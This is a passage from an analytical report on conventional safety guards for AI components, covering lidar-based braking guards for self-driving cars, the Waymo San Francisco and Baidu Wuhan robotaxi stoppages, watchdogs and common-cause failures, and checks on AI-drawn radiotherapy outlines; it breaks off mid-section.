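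Bansal and colleagues drove the simulated car towards a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances, and deleted the vehicle from the AI's list. Below 17.7 m/s, the car with the guard did as well as a car that braked from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 7,565 obstacles that the car could have hit, an automatic comparison counted 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and found 153 inaccurate labels and 10 cases in which the detector had split one vehicle into two. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles. If the obstacles were independent samples, this would put the miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95 per cent confidence. But the same vehicle can appear in many successive frames, so the evidence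 is weaker than that.

The guarantee also has important limits:

- It covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that comes from the side.
- It assumes that the laser beams return. An obstacle that absorbs or transmits the light may not be detected.
- The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise.
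- The guard acts only when the AI has missed an obstacle. If the AI detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the guard doesn't intervene.

Bansal and colleagues leave the deer to the AI because the guard can't determine whether hitting it is safer than swerving or braking in front of other traffic. This is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap. They list the Uber crash among the fatal accidents that motivated the design. Uber's software had detected the woman but predicted the wrong path for her, so a guard that only compares lists would probably not have braked.

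*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a backup perception path without AI to a system with several AI-based paths, so that the vehicle can still operate safely in scenes unlike the training data.

### Letting the guard use AI outputs

The detector in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked car that the AI was going to pass safely. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces this problem by giving the guard the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

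Safety engineers normally forbid a guard to use AI outputs, since the AI's mistakes could then disable the guard. The researchers prove that the original guarantee survives under these conditions:

- The output comes from a function that neither supplies information to the AI's obstacle detector nor receives information from it. Lane detection can qualify, but a program that prepares images for the obstacle detector cannot.
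- Information flows from the sensors to the controls without loops. This rules out outputs that the AI derives from its own list of obstacles, such as a planned path.
- The output is correct. The guarantee applies when the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works.

The guarantee also still requires working sensors and stationary obstacles.

In the main experiment, the researchers placed an obstacle in the next lane and made the AI fail to detect it. With Perception Simplex, the car completed one of ten runs, because the guard usually stopped it. With the guard that used lane information, it completed seven. With the AI alone, it completed all ten, in about 10.5 seconds instead of 15, because the obstacle wasn't in its way. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the AI alone and stopped every time with either guard.

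The researchers also tried having the guard alert the AI's planner to the missed obstacle, so that the planner could look for a way around it before the guard had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator.

These gains are useful, but requiring the functions to be separate does not prevent them from failing together. Low sun could spoil lane detection and obstacle detection at once, even if neither supplies information to the other. A shared failure is more plausible in the main experiment because both outputs came from a single AI model.

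The researchers describe the extra risk in such a case as marginal, but under their own formula it can be large. Suppose both functions have failed. A lane error alone causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90 per cent of the time if no guard intervenes, and a lane error disables the guard half the time. The chance of an accident is then 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and about 51 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. Developers would need evidence that the two functions rarely fail together before relying on Synergistic Simplex.

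### More guards, more false alarms

If any one of several guards can apply the brakes, their false alarms add up. If a car has three guards and each brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about 300 times in 100,000 hours. If the AI misses a dangerous obstacle only once in that time, there are about 300 false alarms for each useful intervention.

Each false alarm carries some risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that motorway drivers often follow much less than 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, so a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Making a guard less sensitive reduces this risk but also makes it miss more real obstacles. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) calls this trade-off a design challenge, especially when sensor data are noisy.

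*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several guarded designs in tests with deliberate faults. A guard based on RSS couldn't keep the car going in any test where an object stayed in front of it. Its interventions also required braking at 8 m/s². A design with three separate channels for perception and planning needed to brake that hard in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s.

A guard can also intervene when the AI is right. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the AI recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. To prevent this, the AI's planner has to choose a manoeuvre that won't trigger the backup, even if another would be better. Developers therefore have to design the AI and the backup together while keeping them different enough that they don't make the same mistakes.

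Voting among sensors is another way to limit false alarms. The table is for three sensors, assuming each one misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, reports a pedestrian who isn't there once in 1,000 scenes, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| The car brakes if | Chance of missing a pedestrian | Chance of braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports a pedestrian | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
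| Two of the three do | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All three do | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

With two-out-of-three voting, no single sensor can cause either kind of mistake. The gain is smaller in practice, because a hard scene can affect several sensors at once.

### What BMW documents about a production car

BMW's *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the methods the company used to develop Personal Pilot L3 and obtain approval for it. The system, now on public roads, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the driver may look away from the road.

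Werling and colleagues describe a system with built-in redundancy and treat learned and conventional components alike wherever they can. In their main example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, since a sensor with no misses so far may still miss a pedestrian later. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

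Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. Werling and colleagues warn that they simplified their examples, particularly the numbers. They also assume independence only for a first analysis, and include a later step for failures that depend on one another. The example therefore explains BMW's method but doesn't measure how safe the car is.

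BMW also improved hazard coverage by limiting where the system operates, which removes hazards that would otherwise need a safeguard. Motorways have few pedestrians and no junctions, and 60 kilometres per hour is slightly below the speed limit that Bansal and colleagues calculated for their simulated guard.

### Hazards that braking does not address

Far more can go wrong on ordinary roads. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. Emergency braking helps mainly in the few categories where the car is about to hit something ahead. Self-driving cars may also fail in ways that human drivers don't, so even a guard that covered all 37 categories might be incomplete.

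Bloomfield and Rushby report that in tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against collisions from the side at junctions. Writing in 2025, they said a US rule would require better systems on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029.

Bloomfield and Rushby also offer the counterargument that, although a car may get into trouble in thousands of ways, in the last second it can do little except brake or swerve. A simple guard that reliably chose the right response could then cover many kinds of crash. The argument is good when the hazard ends in a collision, provided the guard can detect the danger in time.

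Some hazards can be prevented without perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that suddenly turns the wheel so hard that the driver can't correct it. A simple limit on the steering force prevents this. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, perhaps once in 1,000 hours, but the driver can correct that. If the driver is allowed to look away, the limit still prevents sudden turns, but nobody corrects the drift.

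An imaginary self-driving car with a steering limit and the guard from Perception Simplex would have the following coverage:

| Hazard | Safeguard that does not depend on the AI | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses a stationary obstacle ahead | Lidar detector and brakes, below the safe speed | Yes |
| The AI turns the wheel violently | Limit on steering force | Yes |
| A missed pedestrian walks into the car's path | Lidar detector and brakes, with no guarantee | Partly |
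| A car approaches from the side at a junction | None | No |
| The car drifts out of its lane | None | No |
| The car enters a closed road | None | No |

Only two of the six hazards have a full safeguard. The list also leaves out the hazard of a car stopping where it blocks traffic, which extra braking makes worse.

A collision guard wouldn't prevent a self-driving car from driving past a row of cones into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. The closed stretch may be empty, so a planned path along it can pass every check on distance and obstacles. The danger is to workers farther along the road, or to the car itself if it meets construction vehicles while driving as if in normal traffic.

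A conventional guard could compare the car's position with a list of closed roads, much as a geofence keeps a drone inside its permitted airspace. This check would cover only closures that the road authority has reported promptly and accurately. If workers put out cones before anyone updates the list, the car still depends on its AI to recognise the cones.

### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification for AI in road vehicles, adapts two existing standards to machine learning. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the car's perception or decisions aren't good enough. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from the program to the data and tools that developers use to make it.

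Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should start with measurable targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate, derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues object that none of the three documents adequately explains how to derive these targets for a car whose driver isn't watching. Under ISO 26262, developers should also fix every error they find, but no perception system can meet a requirement such as locating every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, however long developers work on it.

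The remaining-rate formula, r = λ[(1 − C) + C·p], can be used to set such a target for one hazard. Suppose the whole car is allowed at most one dangerous event in 10 million hours, the guard catches 99 per cent of the AI's dangerous outputs, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. The AI may then give a dangerous output no more than once in about 110,000 hours. Without the guard, the AI would have to meet the full target of one in 10 million hours by itself, as it still must for a hazard the guard doesn't cover, such as entering a closed road.

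UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products as a whole. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in use.

For example, a developer might claim that a car won't hit pedestrians, and support this with a smaller claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer than a metre, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong, and the developer can act before anyone is hurt. The developer could use a similar indicator for entering closed roads, and review the whole fleet as soon as one car passes the cones.

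## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic: when the missing output is the hazard

Most guards for self-driving cars respond to danger by stopping the car, which helps only if the car can safely stay where it stops. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. This was an availability failure, because the cars lacked a timely, usable decision about whether to go.

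### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Human drivers learn to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns crossing. Waymo programmed its cars to do the same, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

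Waymo (2026) gave the sequence in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state:

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
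| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which is consistent with the remaining 4 per cent.

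SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so not all of the stops were at dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The remote staff answer the cars' questions but don't drive the cars, and a car can reject their advice. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Waymo says that an answer normally takes seconds and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer comes. About 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

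Even a small overload can cause problems in such a system. Suppose each of the 70 people needs 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait more than two minutes. The queue can't grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then they are blocking traffic.

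In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that ranking and assigning requests poorly can make the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An answer is of little use to a blocked car, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services that day, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

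Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address in its current rule-making. The second claim is hard to accept, because an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative conceded that the company "did not perform well".

The city had complained about such obstruction for years. City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counts almost 600 reported incidents with driverless cars by August 2023 and suggests that the true number was much higher. The fire department had tracked 55 cases of interference in six months, according to KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023). Neither figure comes with the miles driven, so these figures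 can't show whether the cars have improved since.

In July 2026, the US road safety regulator wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some cars had blocked ambulances, while others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and cones. A car that drives into an emergency scene has an integrity failure, but making it stop sooner may leave it in the crew's way.

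### Detecting silence

A missing output is one of the easiest failures to detect, because the guard can do it with only a clock, without working out what the right output would have been. Engineers set a deadline for each output, and the component may also send a heartbeat, a short, regular signal that it is still running. A watchdog timer counts down from a fixed value, and each output or heartbeat resets it. If the timer reaches zero, it triggers the fallback.

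Suppose a car's planner sends a new path every 0.1 seconds and the watchdog allows 0.3 seconds between paths. At 15 m/s, the car travels 4.5 metres before the watchdog reacts. A shorter limit would reduce this distance but would also trigger the fallback whenever a busy processor delivered a path slightly late.

The timer needs its own clock and power supply, or a fault that stops the planner may stop the timer too. It also has to monitor a signal that depends on the planner running, because a heartbeat sent by a separate part of the program may continue after the planner has frozen.

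Waymo's link to its remote staff seems to have had a similar gap. A car that can't keep a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over, according to the letter to Markey. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected cellular networks, so some cars may have lost their connection. But Waymo blames the backlog of requests, and says cars wait until somebody deals with them. A deadline on the answer would catch both a lost connection and a slow reply.

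Even with a perfect watchdog, the fallback can still leave the car somewhere dangerous. This happens at a rate of r = λp, where λ is the rate at which the planner stops producing output and p is the probability that the fallback fails. If the planner stops once in 1,000 hours and the fallback fails one time in ten, r is 10⁻⁴ per hour. To reduce r, engineers have to make the planner fail less often or give the car a better fallback.

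### Where stopping is safe

How good the fallback must be depends on what the system can do without the AI:

| System | Fallback | How long it must work |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle | Stop on the spot | A second or two |
| Drug pump | Hold the prescribed rate | Perhaps an hour, until a nurse comes |
| Robotaxi in traffic | Drive to a place where it can park | A minute or more |
| Airliner over an ocean | Fly on and land | Several hours |

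Engineers call the warehouse vehicle fail-safe because it is safe once it has stopped. The airliner has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. A robotaxi needs to be fail-operational long enough to move out of traffic.

To keep working when one channel fails, a system needs spare channels, each a complete unit that can do the job alone. Two channels are enough if the failed one goes silent, because the other takes over. The system usually needs three if the failed channel gives wrong outputs, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which is right.

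The international driving automation standard, SAE J3016, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't finish its trip. Smith has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard. Under that standard, a car that pauses in a live lane until help comes, where a human driver would not, would arguably count as Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as Level 4, which means the car must provide its own fallback. Smith's distinction is useful because it requires developers to specify where the car will stop.

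### A careful guard can stop a fleet

The request for confirmation was a guard against an integrity failure, in which a car misjudges a dark junction and drives into cross traffic. Like other guards, it could replace a wrong output with no output. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the trouble partly to "our system's cautious approach to intersections with fully dark traffic signals". Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

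Suppose a car without the guard would make a dangerous crossing at one in 10,000 dark signals. The guard requests confirmation at the most doubtful 10% of these signals, which prevents 90% of the dangerous crossings.

| | Ordinary day | Large power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals the fleet meets | 20 | 7,000 |
| Expected dangerous crossings without the guard | 0.002 | 0.7 |
| Expected dangerous crossings with the guard | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
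| Requests for confirmation | 2 | 700 |

On the ordinary day, the guard causes two short waits. During the power cut, it prevents 0.63 dangerous crossings on average but produces 700 requests. If a fifth of the answers come too late, 140 cars block junctions. A serious collision is worse than one blocked junction, but it may not be worse than 140 blocked junctions with ambulances on the road. The best setting for the guard therefore depends on how many cars are sending requests at once, which a car can't determine from its own sensors.

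### Spare channels that fail together

Suppose each of two spare channels fails with probability p = 0.001 when the system needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both. The chance that both fail becomes

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 5 per cent, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The second is 0.00095², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷, so it adds little to the total.

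| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If one failure in twenty has a cause shared by both channels, the pair is about 50 times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same weakness only lowers the probability of failure from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the fraction of failures with a shared cause nearly halves that probability.

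A fleet of robotaxis has at least three shared causes of this kind. The cars run the same software, so a rule that makes one car wait will make the others wait in the same conditions. They also depend on the same communication networks and the same remote staff. Waymo has four support sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one site fails, the others take over its work. This protects against a fire at one site but not against a surge in requests, which affects all the sites.

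The network was the likely cause of a similar stoppage in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about stationary cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that some passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. Police said nobody was injured.

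According to 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. A support worker also told one passenger that the network had failed. But Baidu had not published the cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs. In the meantime, China had suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), but had begun to authorise robotaxis again by July.

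### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a simpler onboard fallback that can at least get the car out of a junction without help. The June 2026 final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard would require the car's own system to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Such a fallback has to detect other road users, so it needs its own perception and assurance. Developers also have to isolate it from the main system, as in the Simplex design. It will sometimes make the wrong decision when it moves the car without confirmation.

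Degraded modes, which offer reduced service instead of none, are cheaper. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Its staff also get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Marking a region trades some integrity for availability, which is reasonable in a real power cut but not if somebody marks the wrong district.

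An operator can also withdraw cars before trouble starts. Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm on November 18, 2026, and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The state can also restrict service, as California had just done by ordering Waymo off its freeways. These measures mean fewer rides, possibly when people most need to travel.

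A robotaxi waiting in the street still takes up space and uses power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday traffic on July 4, 2026, and blocked roads for hours. San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

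Staged software updates reduce the risk that a fault in identical software stops every car at once. A company with 3,000 cars might install a new version on 30 of them and wait a week before continuing. A fault that stops every car with the new version would then stop only 30, but the other 2,970 would wait longer for any safety fix in the update. Staging would probably not have revealed the problem in San Francisco, because 30 cars can't overload the remote staff.

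The last remedy is to have enough remote support to handle many requests at once. At 30 seconds per request, answering all 829 cars within one minute would take 415 people, nearly six times as many as Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet. Most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. On-call staff would cost less but might arrive too late, since the service was suspended less than an hour after requests rose. A better option may be to apply one answer to every car at the same junction, although a mistake would then affect them all.

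Outsiders can't judge how many staff are enough. Markey (2026) questioned seven companies and reports that they refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without these figures, neither the city nor the regulator can estimate how large a power cut current staff could handle. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

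## Radiotherapy planning: a dose that can be checked and an outline that cannot

Unlike a robotaxi in traffic, a radiotherapy clinic has a safe fallback. If a treatment plan looks wrong, staff can leave the beam off and usually treat the patient a day or two later. Safety therefore depends mostly on whether anyone notices the error. Staff can find many errors in the radiation dose by calculation and measurement, but if software outlines a tumour in the wrong place, the clinic usually relies on a person to notice.

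### From scan to beam

Radiotherapy uses radiation to kill a tumour while sparing the organs around it. A typical treatment has five steps:

1. A CT scanner images the patient's body in slices.
2. Staff outline the nearby organs and the target on each slice. The target includes the visible tumour and any surrounding tissue that probably contains cancer cells. Staff add a margin of several millimetres in case the target moves.
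3. Planning software chooses beam directions, shapes and intensities that should give the target its prescribed dose and keep each organ below its limit.
4. The software calculates the dose throughout the body.
5. A treatment machine delivers the beams, often in many sessions over several weeks.

Clinics already use AI routinely for outlining. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 626 patients from eight radiotherapy departments in England, six of which used AI to outline organs. Reviewers judged that 16 per cent of the AI's sets of outlines needed no edits, 64 per cent needed minor edits, 16 per cent moderate and 3.5 per cent major.

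Some clinics also use AI during treatment. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the machine takes a new scan at each session because organs such as the bladder change size from day to day. AI outlines the organs near the target, and other software uses these outlines to transfer the target from the original scan to the new one. A doctor approves the result while the patient lies on the couch, and the planning software makes a new plan. An error in the AI's outline of the bladder can therefore shift the target and then the dose.

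### Checking the dose

The physics of radiation in tissue is well understood, so the dose is a checkable output, even if an AI designed the plan. Clinics have three main checks:

- **Machine limits.** The planning software allows only movements and beam settings within the machine's normal range. The machine's log files show whether its parts moved as planned.
- **Independent calculation.** A second program calculates the dose from the same scan and beam settings.
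- **Measurement.** Staff deliver the plan to a phantom, a test object containing radiation detectors, and compare the readings with the dose calculated for the phantom.

In adaptive treatment, there is no time to measure each new plan on a phantom, so the clinic has to rely on calculation.

Two dose distributions never agree exactly. Near the edge of a beam, the dose changes so steeply that a shift of one millimetre can produce a large difference at a given point. Physicists therefore use a measure called gamma, which allows for small errors in both dose and position:

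γ = the smallest value of √[(r/Δd)² + (δ/ΔD)²]

Here r is the distance from the measured point to a point in the calculated distribution, and δ is the difference in dose between them. Δd and ΔD are the permitted errors in distance and dose. A computer tries all the nearby points, and the measured point passes if γ is no more than 1.

Suppose the permitted errors are 2 mm in position and 3 per cent in dose. A detector reads 96 where the plan has 100. The difference is 4 per cent, so comparing the same point gives 4/3 = 1.33, which is above the limit of 1. But 1 mm away the plan has 97, which gives √[(1/2)² + (1/3)²] = 0.60, so the point passes.

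Miften, Olch and colleagues (2018), in *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA*, recommend that at least 95 per cent of points pass with these settings. If fewer pass, physicists should look for a cause, and below 90 per cent they should not normally use the plan. They should also check where the failures are, because if 930 of 1,000 points pass, the other 70 may be scattered harmlessly through muscle or clustered at the edge of the spinal cord.

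*COMP Report*, a survey of Canadian clinics, found that most allow a looser limit of 3 mm for a common type of treatment in which the machine rotates around the patient. A steep dose edge that is 2.5 mm out of place fails with a 2 mm limit (γ of about 1.25) and passes with a 3 mm limit (γ of about 0.83).

### Which dose errors the checks miss

In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) tested 30 head and neck plans and 30 versions with deliberate errors, such as the wrong tissue density or beam energy.

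| Check | Faulty plans missed, of 30 | Good plans flagged, of 30 | Detection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, comparing doses to the target | 4 | 9 | 87% |
| Recalculation, using gamma | 16 | 1 | 47% |
| Phantom measurement, using gamma | 7 | 9 | 77% |

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wegener and colleagues chose the pass marks using the same plans. The phantom measurements missed errors in tissue density in particular, since a phantom doesn't have the patient's tissues. Recalculation can't detect a fault in the treatment machine. The two methods therefore work better together.

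Other studies are less favourable to measurement. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019) compared both methods against 339 results from an independent audit. Recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to unacceptable plans, but neither method was good at finding modest errors. Barnes (2025), in *A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA*, describes a blinded test in which 17 centres each measured 12 plans. Seven centres passed plans with errors that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5 per cent. Barnes concludes that clinics don't necessarily need to measure every plan, but also cites evidence that measurement can detect important errors if the tolerances are right.

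In routine use, the checks flag few plans. Decabooter and Nijsten (2026), in *Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program through retrospective analysis*, reviewed 18,558 plans from a Dutch clinic. Recalculation flagged 239, of which 102 were false alarms. The other 137 had real problems, including 72 in which the planning software had miscalculated the dose in bone or lung and 39 in which the planners had left out a device that holds the patient still. The review can't show how many faulty plans passed. Recalculation could also miss an error in the beam measurements, because the clinic used the same measurements in its planning software.

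### No agreed right answer

None of these checks tests whether the outline is correct. Miften and colleagues state that phantom measurement does not test for outlining errors, and a wrong outline isn't among the problems that Decabooter and Nijsten list. Even a thorough outside audit can leave outlining untested. *Comprehensive end-to-end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* covers 128 facilities in Australia and New Zealand. Between 90 and 96 per cent of plans passed, depending on the treatment site, but the auditors had defined the targets themselves.

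A conventional guard for outlines would need the target's true boundary to check against. Cancer cells can spread invisibly beyond the tumour, so where to draw the boundary is partly a matter of judgement, and experts disagree about it. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, to outline the prostate in 15 patients. They measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The two oncologists' outlines scored 0.78 on average, the same as two 50 ml outlines that share 39 ml. When the oncologists repeated the task at least two weeks later, their new outlines scored only 0.86 and 0.83 against their own earlier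 ones.

A mistake about the target can go unnoticed when the dose calculation is correct. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, demonstrated this with a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which automatically produces outlines and treatment plans from a scan and a short form. In four of 20 prostate plans, they deliberately entered a margin of 3 mm on every side. The clinic's rule was 4 mm behind the prostate, 6 mm on its other sides and 5 mm around the lymph nodes.

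The software met its dose goals for the volumes it had been given. The goal for the prostate was for 98 per cent of the volume to receive at least 57 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The median was 59.0 gray in the volume with the wrong margin, but 56.2 gray in the correct volume, which is below the goal. A second dose calculation would have confirmed the plan, because the software had calculated the dose correctly.

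Improving the dose check does not reduce the hazard from a wrong outline. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 plans have a wrong dose and another 100 have a badly wrong outline. A dose check that catches 99 per cent of the dose errors leaves 101 faulty plans, and a perfect one leaves 100. Keeping the 99 per cent check and adding a reviewer who catches half of the bad outlines would leave 51.

### The case for human review

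Regulators approve outlining software as an aid for clinicians, who must review and approve its outlines. The clinician is therefore the guard, and there are good reasons to think this can work.

AI can improve clinicians' outlines. *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* reports a randomised trial with 97 oncologists in low- and middle-income countries. Those who started from AI outlines produced outlines closer to an expert consensus for several organs. For example, the Dice coefficient rose by 0.10 for the oral cavity and 0.04 for the spinal cord.

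Editing a computer's outline also doesn't always introduce a detectable bias. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool*, four oncologists judged 96 pairs of outlines, each with one drawn by hand and one edited from an automatic outline. They accepted only the edited outline in eight pairs and only the manual one in four. This difference could easily be due to chance, although a sample this small could also miss a modest bias. The automatic outlines came from an older method that adapts outlines from a library of previous patients.

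A clinic also has more than one reviewer. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites studies in which physicists who reviewed plans caught 63 to 67 per cent of errors. Physics review combined with measurements and checks by doctors and therapists caught 97 per cent, which supports the defence in depth that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But that figure is an average over many kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many wrong outlines the combined checks would catch.

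In *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, AI reduced the average time to outline the target from 12.4 to 7.1 minutes, and the organs from 30.7 to 13.4 minutes. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* reports a reduction from 21.2 to 9.25 minutes, including corrections, for ten organs in the head and neck.

Patients don't necessarily start treatment sooner when AI draws the outlines. Inverarity and colleagues found a median of 17 days from scan to treatment with AI and 15 without, a difference that was not significant. Outlines often had to wait for a review session booked in advance. The main benefit was freeing oncologists for other work. They had drawn 86 per cent of the manual outlines and reviewed all of them, but were the first reviewers of only 38 per cent of the AI outlines.

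### What happens to a wrong outline

Reviewers who improve most outlines may still leave large errors in the bad ones. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested this at a German hospital. They chose 13 sections of bladder target outlines where two algorithms for transferring the target differed by more than 5 mm. Nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed where the boundary should have been. Thirteen physicians then corrected the outlines without knowing which algorithm had produced them.

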